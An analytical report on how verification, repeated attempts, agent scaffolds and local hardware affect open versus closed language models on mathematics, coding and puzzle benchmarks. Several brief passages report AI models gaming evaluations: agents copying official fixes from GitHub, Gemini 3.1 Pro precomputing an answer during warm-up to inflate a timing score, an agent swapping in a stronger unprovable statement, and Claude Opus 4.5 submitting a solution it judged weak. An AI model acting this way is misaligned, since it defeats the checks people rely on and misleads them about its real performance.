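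Language models check their own work poorly unless they are trained to do it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that the models of the time could improve their reasoning by reviewing it only when they had outside feedback, such as the result of running code they had written. The paper also recommended comparing self-correction with a vote over several answers, since a review uses compute that could have produced another attempt.

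Two years later, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar weakness in how models check mathematical proofs. Models often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. A model that wrote a proof and judged it in the same response tended to call it correct even when a separate checker easily found the error.

DeepSeek dealt with this by training an open model to check proofs. Experts graded a sample of proofs as sound, nearly sound or broken, and the training algorithm rewarded the checker for giving the same grades. The checker could still give a flawed proof the right grade while inventing flaws, so the team trained another model to judge whether the flaws the checker described were real. They then trained the proof writer to write proofs that the checker would grade highly and to grade its own proofs accurately.

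The finished model, DeepSeekMath-V2, both writes and checks proofs. For the hardest problems it writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 checks in the first round. It then pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight of its reviews and writes 512 revised proofs. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 checks. Many checks can make up for a mediocre checker. If a checker misses a certain flaw 90% of the time and its checks are independent, all 64 will miss it only about 0.1% of the time. Real checks miss some of the same flaws, just as repeated attempts make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure is higher.

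This search solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the final proofs. On a separate set of olympiad-style problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat Google DeepMind's closed Deep Think on the easier half and was competitive on the harder half. Deep Think had reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard four months earlier. DeepSeek's own experts graded its model on that set, so small differences mean little, but an open model with enough checking came close to the best closed one in competition mathematics.

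### Proof assistants and test suites

In some fields a program can check whether an answer is right. Software has test suites, which catch many mistakes but can miss bugs that no test covers. Mathematics has proof assistants, which check every step of a proof written in a formal language. One of them, Lean, accepts almost no false proofs, so f in the formula above is practically zero, and it can pick out one right proof among a million wrong ones.

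The strongest evidence for open models comes from repeated attempts, voting and checking. PutnamBench has 672 past Putnam problems stated in Lean. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces its leaderboard from January 2026, when repeated attempts alone had solved few of the problems. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model that writes a whole proof in one go, had solved 86 with 184 attempts at each problem, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 47 with 1,024.

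Five months later, *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) solved 508 of the 672, or 75.6%, with the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for $294 in fees. Similar systems built on closed models had solved 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.5 for $8,467 and 70% with Gemini 2.5 Pro for about $163,000. V4-Flash is newer than both closed models, which date from 2025, so the comparison favors it. Its low price per token is still an advantage for this method, because search uses so many tokens.

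Chung and colleagues also tested V4-Flash in simpler setups on a random 200 of the problems, which shows how much the checker contributed. The model solved 6.5% of these problems when it wrote whole proofs without help, with 32 attempts at each. It solved 54.5%, also with 32 attempts each, when it could consult Lean and search Lean's mathematical library as it worked. The full system solved 76%.

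The full system first writes a plan that breaks the theorem into smaller claims, called lemmas. It then tries to prove each lemma separately, and Lean checks each proof. When a lemma fails, the system records why and revises the plan, keeping the lemmas it has already proved. On 292 of the 672 problems, it disproved at least one lemma in its own plan. The system solved 200 problems with its first plans and 508 after 16 rounds of revision.

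A crude model in a footnote by Epoch AI helps explain why checking small pieces is effective. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds one time in 1,024, so it takes about 709 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. But if a checker can confirm each step before the model goes on, each step takes two tries on average and the whole problem takes 20, which is about the work of two complete attempts. Search with a checker can therefore solve problems even when p, the chance that a whole attempt succeeds, is tiny, as long as the model can find the steps.

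An exact checker doesn't help when the model can't find the steps of a proof. Chung and colleagues' system failed to solve nine competition problems after 4 to 12 runs on each. It solved all nine when given English proofs written by the closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro. V4-Flash could turn the ideas in those proofs into formal proofs but hadn't found the ideas itself. Sometimes an open model can supply the ideas too. On PutnamBench, English proofs from DeepSeek's own models raised the system's score from 75.6% to 88.8% for under $1,000 extra.

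Closed systems have improved in this field too. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* had solved all 672 PutnamBench problems by August 2026, at an average cost of $74 each. It started with a limit of $100 per problem and raised the limit for those still unsolved. Some systems with open software depend on closed models. Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes it as open source, but Chung and colleagues note that it used Claude Opus 4.5 to solve them.

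On easier formal mathematics, open and closed models perform about equally well. In *Numina Fuse*, Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave seven models one attempt at each of 52 lemmas from established results, with Lean to check their work. The four closed models solved between 49 and 52. Among the open models, Kimi K2.6 solved 49, DeepSeek V4 Flash 47 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 45. Half of the 12 DeepSeek failures came from network timeouts or a host that stopped responding. V4 Flash cost four cents per solved lemma, against 53 cents for Claude Opus 4.8. For this reason, the team uses cheap models for proof search and a frontier model to direct the work.

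Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what it should. In the same team's formalisation of a major result in geometry, people found several faulty statements, including one that an agent had replaced with a stronger, unprovable claim. Formal proofs can also be very long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

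*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, also tests what an exact checker and a large budget can do on open research problems. It consists of 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026, and it requires proofs or disproofs in Lean. With $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two and four other closed models solved none. Epoch then made many more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, bringing the total cost above $220,000. Astra solved two of the problems in all ten attempts at them and three more in four attempts out of ten. Another 172 attempts, spread over most of the remaining problems, all failed.

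The model may still have a modest chance per attempt of solving some of the unsolved problems, since a model with a 10% chance fails five times in a row 59% of the time. But most of the extra money went to failed attempts, even with a leading closed model and a checker that was almost never wrong. Epoch's first results included no open model.

Most technical questions don't come with a checker like this. An engineer may be able to test a design in a simulator, and a chemist to confirm a prediction in the lab after a few weeks. A physicist who asks for a new theoretical calculation can often check it only against units and limiting cases, and otherwise has to rely on votes or another model's opinion.

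### When closed models search too

Users of closed models can also make repeated attempts, vote and check, so these methods narrow the gap only if the open model gains more from them. CAISI estimated that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. By that estimate, GPT-5.5 succeeds 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. If both have an exact checker, V4 Pro needs about four attempts to match one by GPT-5.5. After 16 attempts each, both almost always succeed, so the gap nearly disappears.

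On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 1% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 12.5% of the time. V4 Pro needs 13 attempts to match one by GPT-5.5, and the extra attempts take time, especially on slow local hardware. After 16 attempts each, V4 Pro has a 15% chance of success and GPT-5.5 has an 88% chance, so the gap grows from about 12 points to 73. This calculation treats all tasks of the same difficulty alike. In reality, the weaker model will have almost no chance on some of them, however many attempts it makes.

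Several of OpenAI's models have a Pro version that uses more compute on each answer. The table compares them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as of May 2026, and on the original version of FrontierMath Tier 4, which has 48 problems.

| Model | Index, standard | Index, Pro | Tier 4, standard | Tier 4, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 153.7 | 154.2 | 17% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.1 | 157.7 | 27% | 38% |
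| GPT-5.5 | 158.2 | 159.4 | 35% | 40% |

GPT-5.5 Pro scores about one point higher than GPT-5.5 on the index, while the gap between open and closed models averaged 8 points from January to May. The one-point difference could easily be chance, since Epoch AI's confidence intervals are 155.4 to 165.8 for GPT-5.5 and 155.8 to 167.5 for Pro. But Pro is ahead in all three rows, which suggests a small real gain. An open model that gained as much from extra compute would close about an eighth of the gap.

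Pro versions have gained more on very hard mathematics. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems, including four that no model had solved before. The Decoder gives the standard version's score as 17%, or about eight problems. Epoch ran the Pro version by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the two versions may have been tested under different conditions. The advantage varies a lot between models. It was only two problems for GPT-5.5, and the original GPT-5 Pro scored slightly below GPT-5 on the corrected Tier 4.

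Customers of a Pro version can also repeat their attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the standard model solved 38% of Tier 4 problems in at least one of ten runs, while GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% in a single run. The ten-run figure again depends on the answer key to pick out the right answers, whereas the Pro version had to settle on one answer to each problem without it. Matching a Pro version by running an open model ten times would therefore require a checker about as reliable as that key.

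## What prompts, tools and agent software can add

Prompts, documents, tools and memory change what a model has to work with, while repeated attempts only give it more chances at a problem. Most agent scaffolds, which many developers call harnesses, run the same loop that CAISI used in its tests, in which the model acts and then reads the result. Before each action, the software sends the model its instructions and the history so far.

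Each part of a scaffold fixes only some kinds of failure. Scaffolding can greatly improve an open model that fails because it lacks a fact or loses track of its progress, but it will help very little when the model can't find the key idea, which is a common reason for failure on research problems.

### Instructions and worked examples

Clear instructions correct misunderstandings about what the answer should look like, as Z.ai's short prompt did for GLM-5.2 in competition mathematics. A correct answer can also fail on formatting alone. When METR (2026) compared agent software on its own tasks, its scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR had to rescore those runs.

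Prompts used to do much more than this. Models in 2022 often failed simple arithmetic word problems. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the remedy, called chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples that showed the intermediate steps in the prompt, and the model imitated them. Kojima and colleagues then showed that a general request to reason step by step also worked, so users did not have to write new examples for every kind of problem.

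Reasoning models learn to work step by step during training, so asking them to do it adds little. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), a plain request for step-by-step reasoning helped only marginally, and worked examples from the test's own dataset made reasoning models significantly less accurate. Examples that a model had written itself did less harm, but the most advanced model still did better with no examples. The paper suggests that imitating the examples' style and format distracts a model that already knows how to proceed.

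Part of the apparent decline in gains from chain-of-thought comes from how researchers measure them. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in the no-reasoning condition. When they told 29 open-weight models to show no working, the models answered at length a third of the time. With chain-of-thought, the most accurate of the 36 models they tested scored 2.7 points higher than when asked to reply directly, and 16 points higher than when forced to answer at once. Written reasoning therefore still helps a lot, but users rarely have to request it, and no wording of the request will supply an idea the model is missing unless the user already has it.

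### Documents and code

Retrieval software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. It supplies facts the model lacks, such as a material's properties or the arguments that a library function expects. Small models should benefit most, because they can store fewer facts. The best open model also seems to search as well as its closed rivals. In the table that 问舟 reproduces from Moonshot, K3.1 Pro scored 92.1% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, against 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. An owner who values privacy can index documents locally, but every web search reveals something about the question to an outside company.

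Retrieval can't help a model that doesn't know what to look for, and on a public test it can turn up the answer. In early runs on SWE-bench Verified for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) let coding agents use the web. The DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

Models sometimes make arithmetic errors when they multiply long numbers by predicting digits, and running a short program avoids these errors. Models can also use code to draw graphs, run simulations or test guesses on small cases. But if a model starts from the wrong equation, calculating accurately won't correct it.

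Moonshot's table includes BenchCAD, a computer-aided design benchmark, with and without tools. The difference is large for every model:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 73.0% | 96.2% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | 60.6% | 92.6% | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 72.8% | 92.7% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 41.2% | 81.6% | 69% |

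DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most points with tools, narrowing its gap with Opus 5.5 from 32 points to 15. K3.1 Pro was level with Opus without tools and 3.5 points behind with them. Tools removed a larger share of the closed models' failures than of the open models', probably because stronger models use them better. Either open model with tools would score well ahead of a closed model without them, but most buyers do not face that choice.

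### Memory

A long job can outgrow the context window, and the model then loses track of what it has already tried. Simple software can prevent much of this. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested two versions of a coding agent on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a window of only 20,480 tokens. The ordinary version kept the full conversation, while the modified version shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The modified version solved 72 tasks, against 43 for the ordinary one. The modified software also helped three other models without retuning. Such software matters more to local users, whose hardware may force them to use a short window.

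Another approach is to save everything the model has seen and done and let it search that log. *PRO-LONG* (2026) tests a coding agent that searches its log by writing code. The test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games with no stated rules or goals, where the score depends on how few actions an agent needs compared with people. Access to the log added 18 points, and helped most in games where the current screen doesn't reveal the rules. Further aids, such as note-taking tools and a permanent workspace, added little.

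ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, found an even larger effect in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% at its highest effort with ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which passes on only the notes that a model writes down. It scored 99.9% for less money with a "provider adapter", which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older parts of the conversation. At low effort, the adapter raised its score from 17.5% to 98%. Astra could evidently work out the games with the standard scaffold, but it kept losing what it had worked out.

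Only the provider of a closed model can keep that hidden reasoning, while someone running an open model has the whole reasoning trace and can decide what to keep. CAISI kept DeepSeek V4 Pro's earlier reasoning in its tests because the developer recommends doing so, but a local user with default software might not.

Scaffolds can also carry lessons from one task to the next. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), models worked on AI research and engineering tasks scored from 0 to 1, and each then wrote a short file of lessons for later tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the weakest scores without lessons and gained the most from them, 0.093 on average. In its lessons, it stressed checking constraints and undoing bad changes. It scored zero in 13 of 57 attempts without the lessons and in none with them. Claude Opus 4.7's average barely changed. On one task it spent six rounds applying a caching trick that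 had worked elsewhere but was useless on that task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lessons led it to compute an answer during the warm-up and return it during the timed test, which raised its score without making the program faster.

### Errors over twenty steps

Many scaffolds have the model write a plan and then carry it out one step at a time. Splitting a task this way pays off if something checks each step. Suppose a job has 20 steps, any error ruins it, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It finishes the job with probability

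0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Now add a checker that catches 80% of errors, never rejects a correct step, and gives the model one more try at each step it rejects. A step now succeeds if the first try is right, or if it is wrong, the checker notices, and the second try is right:

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988.

The whole job succeeds with probability 0.988²⁰, or about 79%. Unlimited retries would raise this only to 81%, because most of the remaining failures are errors the checker missed. A checker that caught 95% of errors would raise the success rate to 91% with a single retry.

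The checker hardly helps if one of the steps is nearly impossible for the model. The table compares an open model that gets routine steps right 95% of the time with a closed one that gets them right 99% of the time. Their assumed chances on the hard step are 1% and 12%, roughly the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 in CAISI's ratings.

| Job | Open, no checker | Open, checker | Closed, no checker | Closed, checker |
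|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 routine steps | 36% | 79% | 82% | 96% |
| 19 routine steps and one hard step | 0.4% | 1.4% | 10% | 20% |

On the routine job, the open model with a checker nearly matches a closed model without one. Giving both models a checker narrows the gap between them from 46 points to 17. On the job with a hard step, the open model fails almost every time with or without a checker, and the gap grows from about 10 points to about 18 when both models have one.

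The gains in practice will be smaller because real steps are not independent and a model often repeats an error when it retries. Splitting a task also doesn't fix a bad plan. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.

### Several agents

Some scaffolds divide a job among several copies of a model, which may plan, work in parallel or criticise each other. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same tools, prompts and total computation. The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, in relative terms. On a planning task in which each step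 depended on the ones before it, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent.

Agents in a team share a token budget, so each has less room to work, and their messages leave out much of the information each one has. Teams also amplified errors, by a factor of 17.2 when the agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, and 4.4 when the team had a coordinator.

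Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent scored above about 45% on a task. This would favour weaker models, including most open ones, but the evidence for the threshold is weak. When a single agent scores low by bad luck, the team's gain looks large, so a plot of gain against single-agent score slopes downward even if ability has no effect. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out this problem and avoids it by measuring each model's ability on separate tasks. Kim and colleagues also tested only models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and their statistical model explains 37% of the variation in results.

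Much of the apparent benefit of teams of agents comes from the extra text they write. *PACE* (2026) pools hundreds of published comparisons. On average, teams scored 3.2 points lower than one attempt by a single agent, though one study supplies half of those comparisons, and giving each study equal weight cuts the gap to one point. Teams trailed a single agent allowed several attempts by 5.1 points and won 24% of the time. In an experiment by Tran and Kiela that *PACE* cites, teams were 7.7 points ahead when the models had only 100 tokens, too few to finish reasoning. A single agent was ahead from 500 tokens upward, and reasoning models usually write far more than that on a hard problem.

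*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a pair, one planning and the other acting, on office-software tasks. The pair modestly helped weaker models, but the single agent was consistently better value. Multiple agents can still help by saving context. In Symbolica AI's Arcgentica, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a lead agent leaves the games to subagents that report back in short summaries, so the lead agent's context fills slowly.

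### One model in different scaffolds

Well-made scaffolds mostly get similar results from the same model. METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, let models complete longer tasks than its own general-purpose scaffolds did. Those were ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result, and Triframe, in which subagents suggest several actions and rate them before one goes ahead. METR resampled its results to measure the uncertainty. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively, while its tests had no user to answer questions.

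Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model nothing but a command line. They also ran the same combinations again without changes, to see how much scores vary by chance. The table gives the average share of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified that four of the models passed, over all their runs:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
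|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 82% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52% | 46% | 60% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 42% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44% | 39% | 35% |

Averaged over the seven models, no scaffold was reliably better than another. Changing the scaffold altered the result on about 13% of tasks, about as many as rerunning the same scaffold did. But the choice of scaffold mattered for some models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, while on a larger set of easier tasks Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in either of the other two scaffolds. So someone running a local model can gain something by trying several scaffolds with it, but a scaffold's results with one model are a poor guide to its results with another.

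The choice of agent software, or scaffold, affects token use more than scores. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that scaffolds changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. For a local user, more tokens mean a longer wait.

An average can hide differences between kinds of task. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used private tasks and recent contest problems that the models were unlikely to have seen. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of them in Anthropic's software and 50% in a neutral scaffold. But Anthropic's software was 9 points behind on repository tasks and nearly 24 points ahead on contest problems. The size of that lead is very uncertain because there were only 19 contest problems.

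### Poorly fitted scaffolds

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that changing the agent software around a model, called the scaffold, can affect its score far more than the 2 to 4 points that researchers report as progress between models. According to the paper, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, swapping scaffolds moved one model's score by almost 48 points. An independent group measured swings of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking.

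The choice of scaffold also matters outside software engineering. In *TxBench-PP* (2026), a test of early-stage drug research, the Pi scaffold beat Claude Code by 4.4 points on the Claude models and Codex by 5.5 points on the GPT models, and it led on every model they shared. Upgrading from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 in the same scaffold added 4.6 points, so the choice of scaffold mattered about as much as one model update.

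Liu and Han partly explain why these results conflict with the small differences in controlled tests. Most large gaps come from single runs, and ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points. Scaffolds also differ in how fully they are connected to the benchmark. In one study Liu and Han cite, a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. The biggest effects therefore seem to come more from setups that withhold something the model needs, such as its earlier reasoning or enough room to answer, than from additions to a setup that already works.

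Such setups are more likely to disadvantage open models, because vendors build their software around their own models. Qwen3.8-27B did poorly in OpenCode, where replies hit a length limit and OpenCode did not continue them. Claude Code reaches other companies' models through a compatibility layer. AISI says its setup slightly underrates open models, which fits this pattern. A model trained inside one scaffold can also depend on it. Liu and Han cite a study in which such models lost up to 29 points when moved to another scaffold.

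### Puzzles the scaffold's builders had not seen

A model can score well because its scaffold contains the builders' knowledge of the test. Researchers at Duke University gave Claude Opus 4.6 a hand-crafted scaffold for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that the model scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, therefore separates scaffolds built for the benchmark from general settings available to every customer. He was responding to OpenAI, which had roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the games by keeping its reasoning between moves and condensing old context. The resulting score of 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepts such settings if the company reports them along with the cost. They don't rely on knowledge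 of the games, so there is no obvious reason they would stop helping on new ones. PRO-LONG's searchable log is similarly general, and it also raised scores by up to 2.2 times on NetHack, a much older and more complicated game.

*Beyond Final Scores* measured how much a tailored scaffold helps beyond the tasks and model it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly revised a scaffold for another model, LongCat-2.0, after watching it work on three system optimisation tasks. The final version had instructions to find out what the grader rewards, try one bigger change when progress stalls, and protect the best solution from late mistakes. LongCat-2.0's average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, while GPT-5.5's rose by 0.03 with the same scaffold. There was no clear gain on unrelated tasks, although the advice sounds general.

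The ARC Prize competition tests scaffolds on hidden puzzles. Entrants must run their systems offline on limited hardware, so the conditions are close to those of local deployment. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone with the 27-billion-parameter open model Qwen 3.6, which played the games by writing Python. The team found that hand-crafted tools made the model perform worse. The third-placed entry scored best with all its extra components turned off, and its author warned that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the hidden ones.

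Scores were far higher by the end of the competition. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on private puzzles, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%.

Scaffolds alone did not produce this improvement. Frieder (2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*) describes one of the leading entries, built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Several agents write and test programs that might solve a puzzle, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. The best entries scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Frieder also compressed the model to fit the contest's hardware and trained it further with distillation and reinforcement learning, and credits the result to the whole combination. Another team gave the same model a tool for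 checking its proposed rules and scored 54.44% and 56.67% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, 2026). The 30-point difference must come from a mixture of software and training, and neither paper separates their effects.

### Equally tuned scaffolds

An open system built for a test can beat a closed model in a plain setup. Tufa Labs' 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 is slightly above the 70.3% that GPT-6.2 Astra scored in ARC Prize's standard scaffold, though Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the same scaffold. With a provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The competition and the standard leaderboard use different hidden games, so small differences mean little, but the 27-point gap between Tufa Labs' score and the adapter result is large. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning open system's 91.25% is well above the 79% that CAISI measured for GPT-5.5 in the spring, but the comparison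 is also unequal because GPT-5.5 had no comparable scaffold or extra training on puzzles.

Two studies come closer to a fair comparison, and closed models did best in both. In Liu and Han's tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the best result of any model not made by Anthropic, passing 27 of 45 tasks in the scaffold that suited it best. Opus 5.5 passed 36 in its worst run. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code ranked in the same order in their developers' own scaffolds, a shared one and the open-source OpenCode. Using its developer's software raised Kimi's average score by 0.055, against 0.019 for GPT-5.5. But in the shared scaffold, the best solution Kimi found within a run averaged 0.57, against 0.68 for GPT-5.5 and 0.76 for Opus 4.7, so the gain covers about half of Kimi's distance from GPT-5.5.

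Formal mathematics comes closest to being an exception. Chung and colleagues' system, which uses DeepSeek V4 Flash, beat similar systems that use older closed models, but Logical Intelligence's prover later solved every problem in the same benchmark.

The findings of the two fairer studies may be out of date, since neither included K3.1 Pro. In Moonshot's table, K3.1 Pro scored 43.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a broad test of professional work, against 42.6% for Opus 5.5 and 41.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Liu and Han report that changing only the scaffold moved one model's score on that test by 4.9 points, so different software could easily erase or widen K3.1 Pro's 0.6-point lead over Opus 5.5. Nobody appears to have published a test with repeated runs that compares K3.1 Pro and the current leading closed models using equally tuned scaffolds.

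## The memory, speed and cost of running a large open model yourself

Repeated attempts and agent software make a model generate more tokens. Running a model locally takes enough memory to hold it and enough memory bandwidth (how many bytes per second the processor can read from memory) to generate tokens in a reasonable time.

### Memory for the parameters

A model's parameters take up

bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

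Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to 问舟, it needs 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Even the smaller version would need 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each.

Which size applies depends on the format the developer releases. Moonshot post-trained K3, the model underneath K3.1 Pro, with its parameters rounded to 4 bits, according to a passage from K3's technical report that users quote in the Hugging Face thread *BF16 when?*. The 4-bit model is therefore the original, and there seems to be no 16-bit version to download. K3's files total 1,561 gigabytes, according to the cloud company Hyperstack.

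The total is more than 1.4 terabytes for two reasons. K3 uses a format called MXFP4, in which each block of 32 four-bit numbers shares an 8-bit scale, so parameters in that format take an average of 4.25 bits each. Also, only the experts are in that format. The attention layers, which draw information from earlier tokens, stay at 16 bits, according to NVIDIA's (2026) description of the original files.

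K3.1 Pro appears to ship the same way. Moonshot AI tags the model's files as compressed, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the version on Moonshot's own service as MXFP4. An owner is therefore unlikely to need the 5.6-terabyte copy.

This mistake is easy to make. In another thread, *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3*, the writer of a hardware guide insisted that the files were 16-bit because some of them carry that label. Another user replied that K3 would fit on about 21 Nvidia H100 cards, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits it would need 70 cards, so the mistake would be expensive for anyone buying them.

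The open-source program vLLM, which many owners use to run large models, needs at least eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators for K3, or 16 of the older B200s. Eight B300s fit in one server and have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, which is barely enough for the model, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). K3.1 Pro should therefore run without further compression on one of the most powerful single servers on the market, but on older cards it needs a cluster.

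### Memory for each conversation

Each ordinary attention layer stores some numbers for every earlier token and looks them up to produce each new one, so the model doesn't have to reread the whole conversation every time. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text, and every conversation needs its own.

One user ran K3 on 16 Nvidia H200 cards and posted a report on Hugging Face. The parameters took up about 103 of the 141 gigabytes on each card. The software set aside 8 gigabytes per card for the cache, enough for 308,608 tokens at about 26 kilobytes per token on each card. Six reasoning traces of 50,000 tokens would nearly fill it. A conversation using the full million-token window would need 27 gigabytes on every card, so it would not fit in that cache.

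K3 would need far more memory with a conventional design. Sixty-nine of its 93 attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size memory and selectively overwrites it as the model reads. In an earlier experimental model, this cut memory use by up to 75% on million-token inputs, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The method saves no memory on short conversations, because one layer's fixed memory is as large as an ordinary cache for a few thousand tokens.

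The fixed-size memory makes it harder to reuse earlier computation, which would save a lot of work for agents because they resend their whole history before each action. An ordinary cache allows reuse from any point in the text. A fixed-size memory reflects only the latest point, so the server has to save snapshots along the way. vLLM saves one at the end of each prompt and, optionally, at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens. This feature is off by default for K3, and unless the owner turns it on, they have to wait while the model reprocesses the same history at every step.

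Moonshot reports that over 90% of the input in coding work comes from its cache, according to Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*. Pipeshift warns that a new private installation starts with different traffic and may get a smaller share of its input from the cache.

People who run a model themselves also tend to get a shorter context window. NVIDIA validated its own version of K3 on eight B300 cards with a limit of 196,608 tokens, less than a fifth of what the model can handle. The limit is adjustable, but a longer window leaves room for fewer conversations at once. Window length matters for hard problems because K3 reasons at length before answering. vLLM's developers say that when K3 scores badly on a test, the cause is more often that the software cut off an answer than that the model got it wrong.

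### How fast one user gets an answer

To write one token, the processor has to read every active parameter from memory. That sets a limit on the speed for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, which take up 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Memory that delivers 800 gigabytes a second, about what Apple's M3 Ultra chip offers, allows at most 15 tokens a second. Ordinary desktop memory delivers about 100 gigabytes a second and allows about 2. A 50,000-token reasoning trace would take just under an hour at the first speed and about seven hours at the second. Sixteen such attempts, one after another, would take over 14 hours at the faster speed.

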